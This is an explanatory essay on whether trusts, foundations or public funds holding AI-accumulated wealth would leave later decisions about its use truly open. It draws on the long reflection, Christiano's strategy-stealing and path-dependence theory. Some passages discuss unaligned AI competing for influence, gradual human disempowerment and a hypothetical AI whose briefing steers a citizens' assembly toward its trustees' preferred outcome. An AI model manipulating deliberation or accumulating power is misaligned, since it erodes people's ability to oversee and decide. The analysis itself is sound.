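# How the institutions that hold AI-accumulated wealth may shape later decisions about its use

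## The plan to accumulate first and decide later

Advanced AI may make some people, companies and states very rich, possibly before anyone has a settled idea of what the wealth is for. One proposal is to have AI systems earn, invest and protect wealth on people's behalf now, and let people decide how to spend it later, after they have had time to think and argue. Until then, an institution such as a trust, foundation, company or public fund would have to hold the wealth. The plan works only if that institution leaves people about as free to choose the final uses of the wealth as they were at the start.

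The plan separates accumulating wealth from deciding how to use it because learning what is worth wanting takes longer, and people have been confidently wrong about it before. In a 2018 interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold mistaken views of the same kind. Fixing the final uses of a great fortune now would lock in those mistakes.

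Gathering wealth is a different matter, because rivals keep investing while a community deliberates. At a real return of 5% a year, invested money grows a little more than fourfold in 30 years. A community that left its savings idle for that long while it worked out its values would end up with less than a quarter of what an equally rich rival had made by investing. The rival would get ahead by investing sooner, even if its values were no better. If AI raises returns, the same delay would leave the community even further behind.

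### The long reflection and its critics

The best-known proposal for deciding later is the long reflection, which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted. In MacAskill's 2018 version, humanity first reduces the risk of its own extinction to basically zero. Then perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, before anyone settles the stars or commits civilisation to one course. Humanity might last for billions of years, so he counts 10,000 as next to nothing, and compares it to the time a sensible person takes before choosing a career. In a second interview, Perry (2018), *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he discussed the question of where society ought to be going and said "the key thing is to punt it", perhaps for a million years. He thought it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is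 right and then do it. He preferred to have AI supply arguments while people kept the judgement, or at most handed it over very gradually.

Ord makes the reflection the second step of a three-step strategy, after humanity has made itself safe and before it starts fulfilling its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described it as a public conversation, open to anyone, that could last for centuries and cover questions such as how to govern many planets and whether humanity should have one future or a diversity of them. He said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that we don't have to know today which worlds would be best, and that the present task is to avoid the clearly terrible ones. He also sees little to gain from haste. Whole galaxies pass beyond reach every year, but *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, calls the yearly loss "rather slow" in relative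 terms.

Accumulating first is a more modest and practical plan than the long reflection, which asks everybody to hold off from large irreversible projects. The accumulation plan lets the race continue and uses AI systems to compete in it, so nobody has to persuade the rest of the world to stop. But somebody ends up in charge of a large and growing stock of assets. MacAskill has touched on this problem. One arrangement he floated was to divide the universe into ten billion shares, one per person, and let people trade. He thought the result would be pretty good, but he wasn't sure that anyone could enforce the division far into the future, and he worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners would miss it. He mostly said that the general set-up needed more work.

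His more recent essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), treats the long reflection as one version of a wider idea, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He lists several things this stage might need, including material abundance, a wide range of futures still possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. For an institution holding the wealth, the last two conflict, because rules that stop a demagogue from overturning the arrangements also make it hard for a wiser generation to do so.

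In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) thinks the long reflection would require a world government. Ordinary small choices, correlated across many people and a few decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so a ban on irreversible change would have to cover nearly everything. People would also get used to a static world and see it as proper. And if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

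Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects to the plan of making the world safe first and reflecting afterwards. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power, and the reflection is supposed to examine whether to have either. Any group that expects to gain a lot by acting first also has a reason to abandon the reflection early. Stocker also doubts that there is an answer to find, since Athens and Sparta each achieved goods that the other's way of life ruled out.

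Hanson's objection to freezing society mostly doesn't apply to a fund, because the accumulation plan freezes nothing, and he allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His point about the veto does apply, because a holding body that continues until everyone agrees on the final uses may continue forever. Stocker asks whether, if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depends on. This concern seems to fit a fund even better than it fits the long reflection, since people paid to deliberate by a fund full of AI shares would be in much the same position as Aristotle.

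Later deciders also might not choose better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether gains such as the abolition of slavery might have been luck, and so could be lost over another thousand years. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that the long reflection would damage people's reasoning by halting physical progress. This worry doesn't apply to a plan that lets physical progress continue.

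Lukas Gloor's objection, which MichaelA quotes, is harder to answer. In a discussion of how much weight to put on preventing extinction, Gloor argued against the idea that our descendants can always sort out the moral questions. Leaving those questions to them works if careful, well-meaning people who are willing to change course control the future, but in that case most of the bad outcomes have already been averted. The danger lies in the cases where things pass a point of no return before such people get a say. Applied to a fund, the objection is that keeping money safe for wise deciders achieves little if the fund's own growth helps determine who the deciders are.

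The length of the wait matters because existing law and institutions offer guidance only for a wait of a few decades. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, collects proposals ranging from Ord's centuries to MacAskill's million years. No trust or treasury has lasted anywhere near a million years.

### Who can hold the wealth

Four legal forms are the obvious candidates. The details vary from country to country, but the broad division of powers is as follows.

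| Form | Who owns the assets | Who manages them | Who benefits | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The trustees, who hold legal title but not for their own benefit | The trustees, or managers they hire | Named people, or a charitable purpose | Whoever has that power under the trust deed; failing that, usually a court |
| Foundation | The foundation itself, which has no shareholders | A board | The purpose in its charter, and those who receive its grants | Usually the board, within limits that the charter and the regulator set |
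| Company with a stated public purpose | The company, which in turn belongs to its shareholders | Directors and executives | Shareholders, and the public so far as the directors pursue the purpose | Directors and shareholders, by vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund) | The state | A central bank, a ministry or a state investment agency | Citizens, through the government's budget or direct payments | The legislature, or in some countries the government alone |

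The last column matters most to anybody who wants to decide later. A trust deed can long outlast its founder's intentions, because it is designed to protect the money from people who would like to spend it on something else. The same protection may also block people who want to change the plan because of what they have learned in the meantime. A sovereign wealth fund is much easier to redirect where an ordinary law governs it, since a parliamentary majority can change how the money is used at any time. This keeps the decision open, but it also lets present voters spend the money before the reflection is over.

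United States law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, so it has to start choosing uses at once rather than simply accumulate wealth. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, the best-known American company form with a stated public purpose, must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose. But only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so, not the public that is meant to benefit. Founders can also combine forms, as with the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation.

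None of the four gives a role by default to the people who are supposed to make the later decision. The founders have to write that role in, and someone has to honour it decades later.

### Constraint and capture

Suppose a trust holds $1 trillion in AI company shares for 30 years, and its trustees choose their own successors. A citizens' assembly, made up of members of the public chosen by lottery, is then to hear evidence, deliberate and vote on the final uses of the wealth. This plan could go wrong in two different ways.

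One way the holding body can shape later decisions is by constraining them. Its rules or form remove some final uses or make them more expensive, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose the assembly concludes that the world would be better off with much less AI. All of the trust's money is in AI shares, so acting on that conclusion would destroy a good part of what the assembly has to spend on everything else, a cost that was not apparent in year 1. Or suppose the assembly wants to divide the money equally among everyone alive, which would come to about $120 each if the fund had not grown. If the founders wrote "charitable purposes" into the deed, a court may well find that a payment to rich and poor alike is not charitable, which would rule out that option.

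The other is capture, where those who run or profit from the holding body steer the decision to serve themselves. The trustees appoint successors who think as they do, and those successors do the same. By year 30 the board is paying for the assembly's staff, suggesting the experts and drafting the list of options, and the first option is to extend the trust for another 30 years. The trustees may be sincere, since they have spent their careers on the fund and believe in it. They also stand to lose their fees, which at a tenth of 1% on $1 trillion come to $1 billion a year. The AI companies would prefer that such a large shareholder not sell its shares.

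Ian Shapiro (2017) has described this risk in democratic politics. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, he argues that people with intense preferences and abundant resources all too easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation, and use their leverage to bargain for the outcomes they prefer. Trustees with a trillion dollars and a strong wish to carry on fit this description about as well as lobbies do.

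One way to tell capture by the trustees from the constraint is to imagine trustees who have no stake in the outcome and no opinion about it. Capture would disappear, but the constraint would be unchanged, because AI shares would still lose value if the assembly voted for less AI.

In practice, constraint and capture overlap. The rule that trustees choose their successors doesn't forbid any final use of the wealth, but it makes capture much easier. The default if the assembly reaches no decision can do the same. If the trust simply carries on, the trustees gain from every deadlock. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other. A broad power to rewrite the deed would loosen the constraint, but if the trustees hold that power, it gives them a new means of capture.

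Four views compete about how free the assembly's choice would really be:

- AI systems can gather what Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, calls flexible influence, resources and power whose use their owners can settle later, while people reflect undisturbed, so the assembly would inherit a larger fund and an open question.
- Early institutions, in the economist Douglass North's sense of the rules of the game, narrow later choices even when everybody acts in good faith, so 30 years of living with the trust would close off some final uses and make others look natural.
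- Those who hold the wealth will steer the decision, because they have the money, the information and the motive, and the assembly will have sat for only a few months.
- Founders who foresee these dangers can design the institution to keep the decision open, by settling in advance who may change its terms, who chooses its trustees and what happens if nobody decides.

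## The view that accumulation and reflection can be kept apart

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the most developed case for accumulating resources first and deciding how to use them later. He was writing about competition with rival AI systems, not about trusts or foundations. He asked whether people who haven't worked out what they want are bound to lose ground to an AI system that already has a fixed goal. He thinks they mostly aren't, as long as they have equally capable AI systems that do what they ask.

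### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano supposes that people control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people don't share, controls the other 1%. The AI seems to have an advantage that could leave people with less than 99% of the universe's resources in the end. If it only wants paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, it can plan for them from the first day, while people have to collect things that will be useful whatever they later decide.

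His reply uses a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's model, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total of 1. The shares can depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The rules are the same for all players, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

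For the 99% case, k is 100. Suppose the people divide into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's side, and each group copies the AI's way of choosing, independently of the others. All 100 sides are in the same position, so each can expect the same share. Since the shares add up to 1, the AI can expect 1% and the people 99%. The people don't need to know the hidden fact, because the 99 copies gain whatever the AI's strategy gains from it.

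Taylor also shows that a minority has no such protection. In a game that pays only those players who pick the most popular of 1,000 actions, a majority can choose one at random and play it together, leaving an outsider with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting anything. A trust would be in the minority because it would own far less than half of the world's wealth. Copying good investors may serve it well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will keep its share.

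The model also leaves out some of what makes real competition difficult. Its total never shrinks, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy it. Christiano points out that a group with 1% of the power might threaten to wreck the world unless it gets half, and the other 99% can't copy that. Taylor worries that the best way to gather resources depends on where you start. People would have to copy how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and she doesn't think it is obvious how to infer that from its behaviour.

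For the real world, Christiano uses a looser strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. The easiest case is money. If an unaligned AI can get rich by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits into its owners' account. The aligned AI must be as good as its rival at working out what brings influence, but it doesn't have to spy on the rival. Its instructions are, in effect, to get into a good position and ask the user later what to do with it.

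He thinks that leaving the goal open does little harm. The outcomes possible in the long run depend mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can change yet, so present choices mainly affect whose preferences will count and for how much. How much people save matters more. If they put only a tenth of their resources towards the long-term future and the AI puts in everything, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence rather than 1%.

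Christiano says the assumption isn't really true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people may not manage to build aligned AI at all. He still considers it a good enough approximation to act on. Readers were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the post, 23 of them estimated the probability that it is good enough to act on. The median estimate was 28%, and only four were above 50%. The sample was small and self-selected.

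### Alice and Bob

Extra time helps only if people can think well while they have it. In a second essay, Christiano distinguishes between competition, such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars, and deliberation, in which people learn about the world, talk to each other and settle their disagreements. He worries that AI will speed up competition until it derails deliberation, and that people would then hand power to whichever AI was available first and take up whatever ideologies spread best.

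He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who would like time to work out what they want. They could agree to stop competing, as the long reflection requires, but then they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Or they could keep competing and try to stop the competition from affecting their conclusions. Without AI they can do this only in part, because years of struggle will change them.

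With aligned AI, Alice and Bob can delegate. Alice's AI makes money for her, keeps her safe, and fights for her if it must, and Bob's does the same for him. Eventually their own efforts would add so little that they may as well spend all their time deliberating. When Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI to use its influence accordingly. If both AIs are competent enough to shield their owners from the effects of competing, the competition shouldn't much affect the result of their deliberation.

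Christiano imagined a wait of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and has said that even this might not be realistic. That wait is close to the example trust's 30 years and far shorter than MacAskill's 10,000. He doesn't want people to transform themselves in the meantime, and expects many of them to go on living recognisable lives and changing slowly.

Christiano also doubts that separation is wholly good, because competition weeds out some bad thinking. Alice might never consider what her resources are for. Bob's community might reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. Normally both would lose influence to people who think harder, but they could keep it if their AIs protect them. Wei Dai, a programmer who has often criticised Christiano's proposals, suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind, and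 that these habits may decay without that pressure. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a 10% loss from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid.

Neither number is based on data, but the disagreement matters for a fund. Bad reasoning can't bankrupt an assembly with a trillion dollars. Christiano worries less that people will reason badly forever than that they will lock in a poor view early, and he leans towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. A perpetual trust deed is a much older kind of binding commitment, and the same reasoning seems to count against it.

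### Persuasion and the balance of power

In the Alice and Bob case, Christiano worries most that persuasion could undermine the separation. Someone who can change what Alice wants doesn't have to defeat her AI. She could refuse to talk to anyone who might manipulate her, but people learn and settle disagreements by talking. Some views are also more persuasive than others, and Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win more converts than a subtler one. People could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree not to manipulate each other, but he expects this to be messy and doesn't think full separation is possible. Similarly, a company that couldn't outperform the example trust's AI in the market could still lobby the assembly.

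The balance of power causes trouble even if everybody argues honestly. Suppose Alice and Bob start talking before either knows who will end up richer. They talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete as fast as they can, and Bob has clearly won before they reach an agreement. At the start, both would have promised to treat the loser with respect, but Bob now has much less reason to. If they had hurried, they would have had to settle a precise deal before thinking it through.

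Christiano says he has no real answer to this. He suggests that the two might agree early on not to find out who is winning until they have a fuller agreement, or to divide things later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to before they knew. The founders of a trust are better placed, since they can write a division into the deed before anyone knows how the investments will turn out. The example trust's $1 trillion would grow to about $4.3 trillion after 30 years at 5% a year, and to about $66 trillion at 15%. But if the founders fix the shares in year 1, they settle part of what the deed was supposed to leave to the assembly.

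### Institutions with their own agendas

The third failure on Christiano's list is that some values may gain influence because it is easier to build effective institutions around them, even if few people would have chosen them. He imagines a society that ends up pursuing elaborate versions of short-term metrics because large groups work much better that way.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who sorted the eleven failures into groups in a comment on the post, describes this one more precisely by saying that it's easier to build institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. This is a serious problem for the example trust, because anybody can check its return every quarter, but even in year 30 it is hard to check whether it has left people as free to choose as they were at the start. Founders who want a competent trust will set targets for returns, hire people who meet them and replace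 people who don't, but they have no comparable way to pick staff for keeping the question open. None of this takes bad faith, so it is constraint rather than capture, though people picked for their returns may well be the ones who most want the trust to carry on.

Christiano worries less about institutions than about AI because he thinks institutions are worse than individual people at pursuing ends of their own. A company of 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one person, but mostly because of its alliance with its employees and shareholders, and it uses most of its influence to earn them more wages and dividends. When companies behave antisocially, it's usually because many influential people want them to for the money. Bureaucracies can seem to have drifted from what anyone wants, but he thinks they are much worse than people or corporations at defending themselves and acquiring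 resources. He expects this weakness to last over the medium term, and says he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment weren't an issue.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the separation may not last. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to take part. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, that income stops going to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't fix this, because the systems could do exactly as their owners ask while everyone else lost influence.

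Their argument is about whole economies that don't yet exist, so it can't show that Christiano is wrong about today's companies, but it does weaken his reassurance in the case of a trust. If AI replaced the employees in his company of 10,000, the wages would disappear but the dividends would remain, and the example trust would receive the dividends on its shares. Employees can quit and shareholders can sell, which gives a company some reason to look after them. The trust's intended beneficiaries can do neither before year 30. If the trust doesn't need their work or their money, it is hard to see what would hold it to its purpose apart from the deed and the courts.

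Christiano also describes a parliament with obscure rules, where someone who knows the procedure can advance one set of values through manoeuvres that people with other values can't copy. He thinks strategy-stealing may then work only for whole groups that keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he isn't sure it works even then. The citizens' assembly could easily become such a parliament if the trustees write its rules. Its members could leave and found another assembly, but the trust would keep the money.

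### Decisions that come up before the assembly meets

Wei Dai also doubts that gathering resources is neutral between later goals. A rival may pursue its goals by using up something people would have valued. An AI that copies the rival uses it up too, and people find out too late what they have lost. Dai set this worry aside for Christiano's plan, under which people would work out what they want before they touch most of the universe's resources. But it applies to a fund on Earth. If the fund makes its money by turning farmland and forest into data centres for 30 years, an assembly that wants the forest can't simply buy it back.

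People may also fail to see which resources are worth gathering. These could include reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take decades to develop. Christiano answered that a user who expects rivals' holdings to be more useful can have the AI gather those instead. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You can see that it is getting the better position, but all you can do is let your own program choose every move. People who set up the trust might likewise have to give up any say in what it gathers to keep up with its rivals, and keep only the decision at the end.

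Some decisions may be impossible to postpone. Dai's exotic example is bargaining with civilisations elsewhere, where doing a great deal of computing before deciding may be a disadvantage. Finnveden replied that only learning related to such bargains should matter, so research on better cooling for computers would be harmless. The example trust faces a more ordinary version of the problem, because it holds voting shares in AI companies, whose shareholders elect directors and sometimes approve mergers. By the time the assembly meets, the trustees will have voted at 30 years of annual meetings, or abstained and left those choices to the other shareholders. Some of those votes will have affected how much AI there is in the world, a question the assembly might have wanted to consider.

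### Lotteries, equal shares and votes

Christiano touches on wealth that many people own together while discussing a different problem. AI systems with simple, explicit goals can merge their interests into one compromise and act as a coalition. People who want flexible influence can't do this as easily, because they have to govern their shared wealth before they know what it is for. He thinks there are tolerable solutions.

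Christiano suggests that people who hold wealth jointly could hold a lottery and give the winner control of all of it. Delaying the draw would give them time to grow wiser and to bargain over what the winner may do before anyone knows who it is. They could also divide the wealth equitably and negotiate afterwards, or keep it together and hold votes that can overrule certain uses, perhaps with trusted parties in charge of some decisions. Christiano adds that many of these methods work much better among people who expect to have fairly similar preferences or who trust each other to behave decently. Dai is less hopeful, replying that coordination could be hard and that Robin Hanson thinks governance is hard.

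For the example trust, a lottery among everyone alive would give each person about a 1 in 8 billion chance at $1 trillion, worth on average about $120, the same as an equal share. No deadlock could stop it. But somebody has to look after the money until the draw, so a lottery held 30 years from now would still need trustees. Votes that can overrule uses of the money protect people from the worst choices, but somebody still has to decide what goes to a vote.

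Equal division at the start comes closest to the case of Alice and Bob, because it removes the common holder. But $120 buys very little on its own, and people have to pay together for many of the things an assembly might want, such as a cure for a disease. They would have to pool the money again, which would require a common holder.

### Whom the AI answers to

Alice and Bob each deal directly with their own AI, whereas in the example trust the trustees act as intermediaries. In the discussion under his post, Christiano says that an AI described as corrigible, meaning open to correction, has to be corrigible by somebody, even if the speaker doesn't say who. Alice's AI is corrigible by Alice, and the trust's AI is corrigible by the trustees for 30 years.

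Suppose the AI is perfectly aligned with the trustees. They ask for high returns and get them. Then they ask it to write a briefing for the assembly on what to do with the money. Since they sincerely believe the trust should continue, the AI writes an excellent case for continuing it. It hasn't malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone, and a more capable AI would write a more convincing briefing. Better alignment with the trustees could therefore make accumulation and reflection harder to keep apart.

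The founders might try to align the AI with the assembly instead, but the assembly doesn't exist until year 30. They might tell it to serve whatever people would want after careful reflection, but then somebody has to specify which people and what counts as reflection. Dai points out that nobody has shown an AI would reliably learn either. Whoever writes the specification gets much of the influence that the plan was supposed to leave open.

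Christiano's argument gives decent grounds for thinking that a fund with good AI could keep up with its rivals while people think, at least if the majority doesn't combine against it. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the fund wouldn't influence their thinking. To prevent such influence, the trustees would need to have no part in choosing the assembly's members, paying its staff or drafting its options, and the AI managing the money would have to stay out of the debate. Even then, the constraint that comes with a portfolio of AI shares would remain.

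## The view that early institutions narrow later choices

Economists and political scientists who study how institutions develop argue that people adapt to the rules they live under, and that these adaptations make other rules harder to adopt. Their argument is a further reason to doubt that a fund would leave its final uses open, because the citizens' assembly that meets in year 30 might have fewer realistic options than the founders had in year 1.

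### Rules, organizations and skills

Douglass North made this argument in his 1990 book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* and restated it in a 2005 essay, *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*. He mainly wanted to explain why poor countries don't simply copy the institutions of rich ones and catch up. Applying his argument to a trust that holds AI shares is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

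In North's terms, institutions are the rules of the game, which include laws, informal norms and the way people enforce both. Organizations are the players, meaning groups whose members share an objective, such as firms, political parties and universities. The example trust's deed is an institution, while the trust's board, its staff and the investment firms it hires are organizations.

The rules determine which skills are profitable, and organizations that want to survive acquire those skills. North writes that if piracy brings the highest return in an economy, its organizations will invest in becoming better pirates. Their skills then affect which opportunities they notice and which rule changes they seek. Organizations also build contracts and working relationships around the existing rules, and many couldn't survive without those rules. So they press for changes that suit what they already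 do, and institutions usually change a little at a time.

Suppose the example trust's deed rewards growth. The trustees hire people who can value AI companies, and by year 10 the staff know a great deal about chips and the financing of data centres. They ask for permission to borrow, and later to buy unlisted companies. Both requests are reasonable, and granting them makes the trust better at investing but not at running hospitals or handing out money. If the assembly wants hospitals in year 30, somebody has to build the expertise from nothing, whereas the staff could buy more AI shares in an afternoon.

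North thinks competition speeds up institutional change because organizations with rivals have to keep learning, while secure monopolies don't. The trust competes with many other investors, but it has no rival as the holder of this particular trillion dollars. If the trustees fail to keep the question of the money's final uses open, no other organization can take the money over by offering to do so more faithfully. North's account suggests that the trust would get steadily better at investing but face little pressure to get better at anything else.

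North's later work gives beliefs a larger role. People build institutions on their ideas of how the world works and how it ought to work, and those ideas tend to change very slowly. He warns that new formal rules produce the intended results only if informal norms change as well. An assembly might rewrite the trust's deed and find that the staff still treat every grant as a loss to the fund. The assembly's members would also have grown up reading about the trust's returns. If the public has spent 30 years judging the trust by its earnings, some people will have come to think its purpose is to earn money.

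Later deciders may not be wiser than earlier ones. In his Nobel lecture, North said that human learning shapes how institutions evolve over time, but he didn't think that people reliably learn the right things. The later essay says that people have got it wrong far more often than right. The world keeps changing as they learn about it, and different people can draw different lessons from the same events without finding evidence that forces them to agree. Thirty more years of learning could therefore strengthen people's belief in whatever the trust happened to be doing.

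### Why leaving gets harder

North borrowed a list of four mechanisms from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who had used it to explain how a technology can beat its rivals without being the best. The political scientist Paul Pierson sets out the list and extends it to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). All four mechanisms produce what economists call increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes staying on it more attractive relative to leaving. These returns are unrelated to investment returns, such as the 5% a year that the trust might earn on its shares.

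Set-up costs are the simplest of the four. Suppose creating any body that can safely hold $1 trillion costs $2 billion in legal work, software and security. In year 1 the founders must pay this whether they choose a trust or a public fund, so if the public fund would be worth $1 billion more to them, they should choose it. But if they choose the trust by mistake, the assembly would have to pay another $2 billion in year 30 to gain $1 billion, and it would be sensible to keep the trust. This wouldn't be throwing good money after bad because, as Pierson points out, the old spending goes on producing benefits, while the alternative needs a large new investment. Still, $2 billion is only 0.2% of the trust's assets, so set-up costs alone wouldn't stop an assembly that strongly preferred a public fund.

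Learning effects are probably larger. People get better at a complicated system by using it, and they then improve it in ways that suit their experience. The trust's staff would have had 30 years of practice at holding AI shares and none at distributing a trillion dollars. The assembly would be comparing a working operation with a plan on paper, so holding the shares may look safer even if distribution would be just as safe after ten years of practice.

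Coordination effects arise when an activity becomes more useful to each person as others take it up. A chip maker might borrow on the assumption that the trust won't sell its shares. A government might come to rely on taxes from the companies the trust owns, and smaller funds might copy its deed, so that lawyers and courts get used to the wording. EH.net's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. None of the original track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge persists because railways hardly ever replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old parts around it. A board whose trustees choose their own successors changes in much the same way. By year 30 every founding trustee may have gone, but each newcomer will have had to fit in with the people already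 there.

Arthur's fourth mechanism is adaptive expectations. If people expect an option to lose, they avoid it, which helps to make it lose. Campaigners who expect the assembly to extend the trust may not prepare detailed plans for spending the money, leaving the assembly with few to consider. If investors instead came to believe in year 25 that the assembly would sell everything, they might sell their own AI shares first and push down the price. The assembly would then raise less money by selling, which would give it another reason to keep its shares.

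North thought these effects were strongest where many institutions depend on each other, forming a web that "produces massive increasing returns". A single unusual trust would probably be fairly easy to dissolve, but it would be much harder to dissolve if tax law, pension funds and a dozen other trusts had come to depend on it.

### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a period when several paths are open and the choice between them has lasting effects. Pierson adds that the choice lasts because something keeps reinforcing it, and that a small event can matter as much as a large one if it happens early enough. Scott Page (2006), in an essay also called *Path Dependence*, retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions in the 1930s but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped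 employers from attracting workers with higher pay but let them offer benefits, so some began to provide health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and more employers followed, so the wage controls helped determine how Americans would later pay for health care.

The equivalent for the trust would be the few months when the founders draft the deed. They might argue for weeks about the investment policy, then run out of time and copy the clause on choosing trustees from an older deed. The trustees could change the investment policy fairly easily in year 5, but the copied clause would determine who those trustees were.

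Pierson notes that an event that would have mattered a great deal early on may have no effect if it comes too late. This is awkward for the accumulation plan, which deliberately leaves the most careful thinking until the end. The assembly will know more than the founders did when they made their choices, but it will be able to change less.

He also argues that these effects are stronger in politics than in markets. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, and an inventor with a better product can sell it, but a citizen who dislikes a law still has to obey it. Firms can use prices and profits to see when they are going wrong, while political actors pursue many aims at once and often can't tell which policy caused which result. People then fit new information into beliefs they already hold. A badly designed parliament is also less likely than a badly designed company to be replaced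 by a rival.

Political actors also tend to have short horizons. In 1981, when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension scheme, the budget director David Stockman is said to have answered that he wouldn't waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The drawbacks of changing course are usually felt at once, while the benefits go to whoever is in office later. Political institutions are also often designed to be hard to change. The European Union requires unanimity for some reforms, and amending the US Constitution takes several large majorities. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, explains that people who expect their opponents to take power may deliberately build structures "that even they cannot control".

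A trust resembles a market in that its investments have prices, and a political system in that its beneficiaries can't take their business elsewhere. Trustees who never face an election may look further ahead than Stockman did, and Pierson allows that bodies such as independent central banks may encourage longer-term thinking. But the founders, like Moe's politicians, have reason to make the rules hard for anyone to change, including themselves, because a deed that could easily be changed in year 5 might leave nothing to decide about in year 30. Pierson also notes that people with authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, though this is capture rather than constraint.

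Pierson's evidence for persistence includes the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of very large American voluntary associations, mostly groups that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that size for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it a century or more after their founding. This is impressive for groups whose members can leave whenever they like. But the other 30 had dropped below that size, and all 40 had been unusually successful to begin with.

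In Pierson's account, institutions keep changing within limits until something weakens whatever was reinforcing the old arrangement. Other scholars have studied how institutions can change gradually without a crisis. Governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did with metric measures. Pierson considers this a modest example, because the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. An assembly with legal authority over the trust could solve that kind of problem by ordering every fund that had copied the deed to adopt a new one on the same day. But an order couldn't give the staff 30 years' experience of running hospitals.

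### The Polya urn

A game called the Polya urn shows how early accidents can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red's share of the balls eventually settles toward a fixed value, and before the first draw every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

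Suppose 8 of the first 10 draws are red. The urn now holds 9 red balls and 3 black ones, so red's share is 75%. The expected final share is also 75%, because each draw leaves the share unchanged on average. With r red balls and b black ones, the variance of the final share is rb / [(r + b)² (r + b + 1)]. For 9 and 3, this is 27/1,872, or about 0.0144, which gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Black has only about a 3% chance of ending up with the majority.

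Later draws change the share much less. In the last three rows below, red's share stays at 75% so that only the number of balls differs.

| Balls in the urn | Red's share now | Fall in red's share if the next ball is black | Standard deviation of red's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16.7 points | 28.9 points |
| 12 | 75% | 5.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 75% | 0.7 points | 4.3 points |
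| 1,000 | 75% | 0.07 points | 1.4 points |

Suppose red draws stand for decisions that favour keeping the trust invested, and black draws for decisions that favour preparing to spend the money. A black draw in the first year could change the trust's character, but one more draw of either colour would hardly matter after a thousand. Pierson uses the urn to make this point about politics, and concludes that the sequence of events is crucial.

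Page shows that the order of the draws doesn't matter once the totals are known. Eight red draws in ten leave the urn 75% red whether the two black ones came at the beginning or at the end. Early draws still matter, because they make later draws of the same colour more likely. Page calls dependence on the totals alone "phat dependence", with "phat" as an anagram of "path", and keeps "path dependence" for cases where the order itself matters. He also describes an urn in which the first draw determines the colour of about half of all the balls ever added, the second about a quarter, and so on. A trust may be closer to that urn, because every later decision has to comply with the founding deed.

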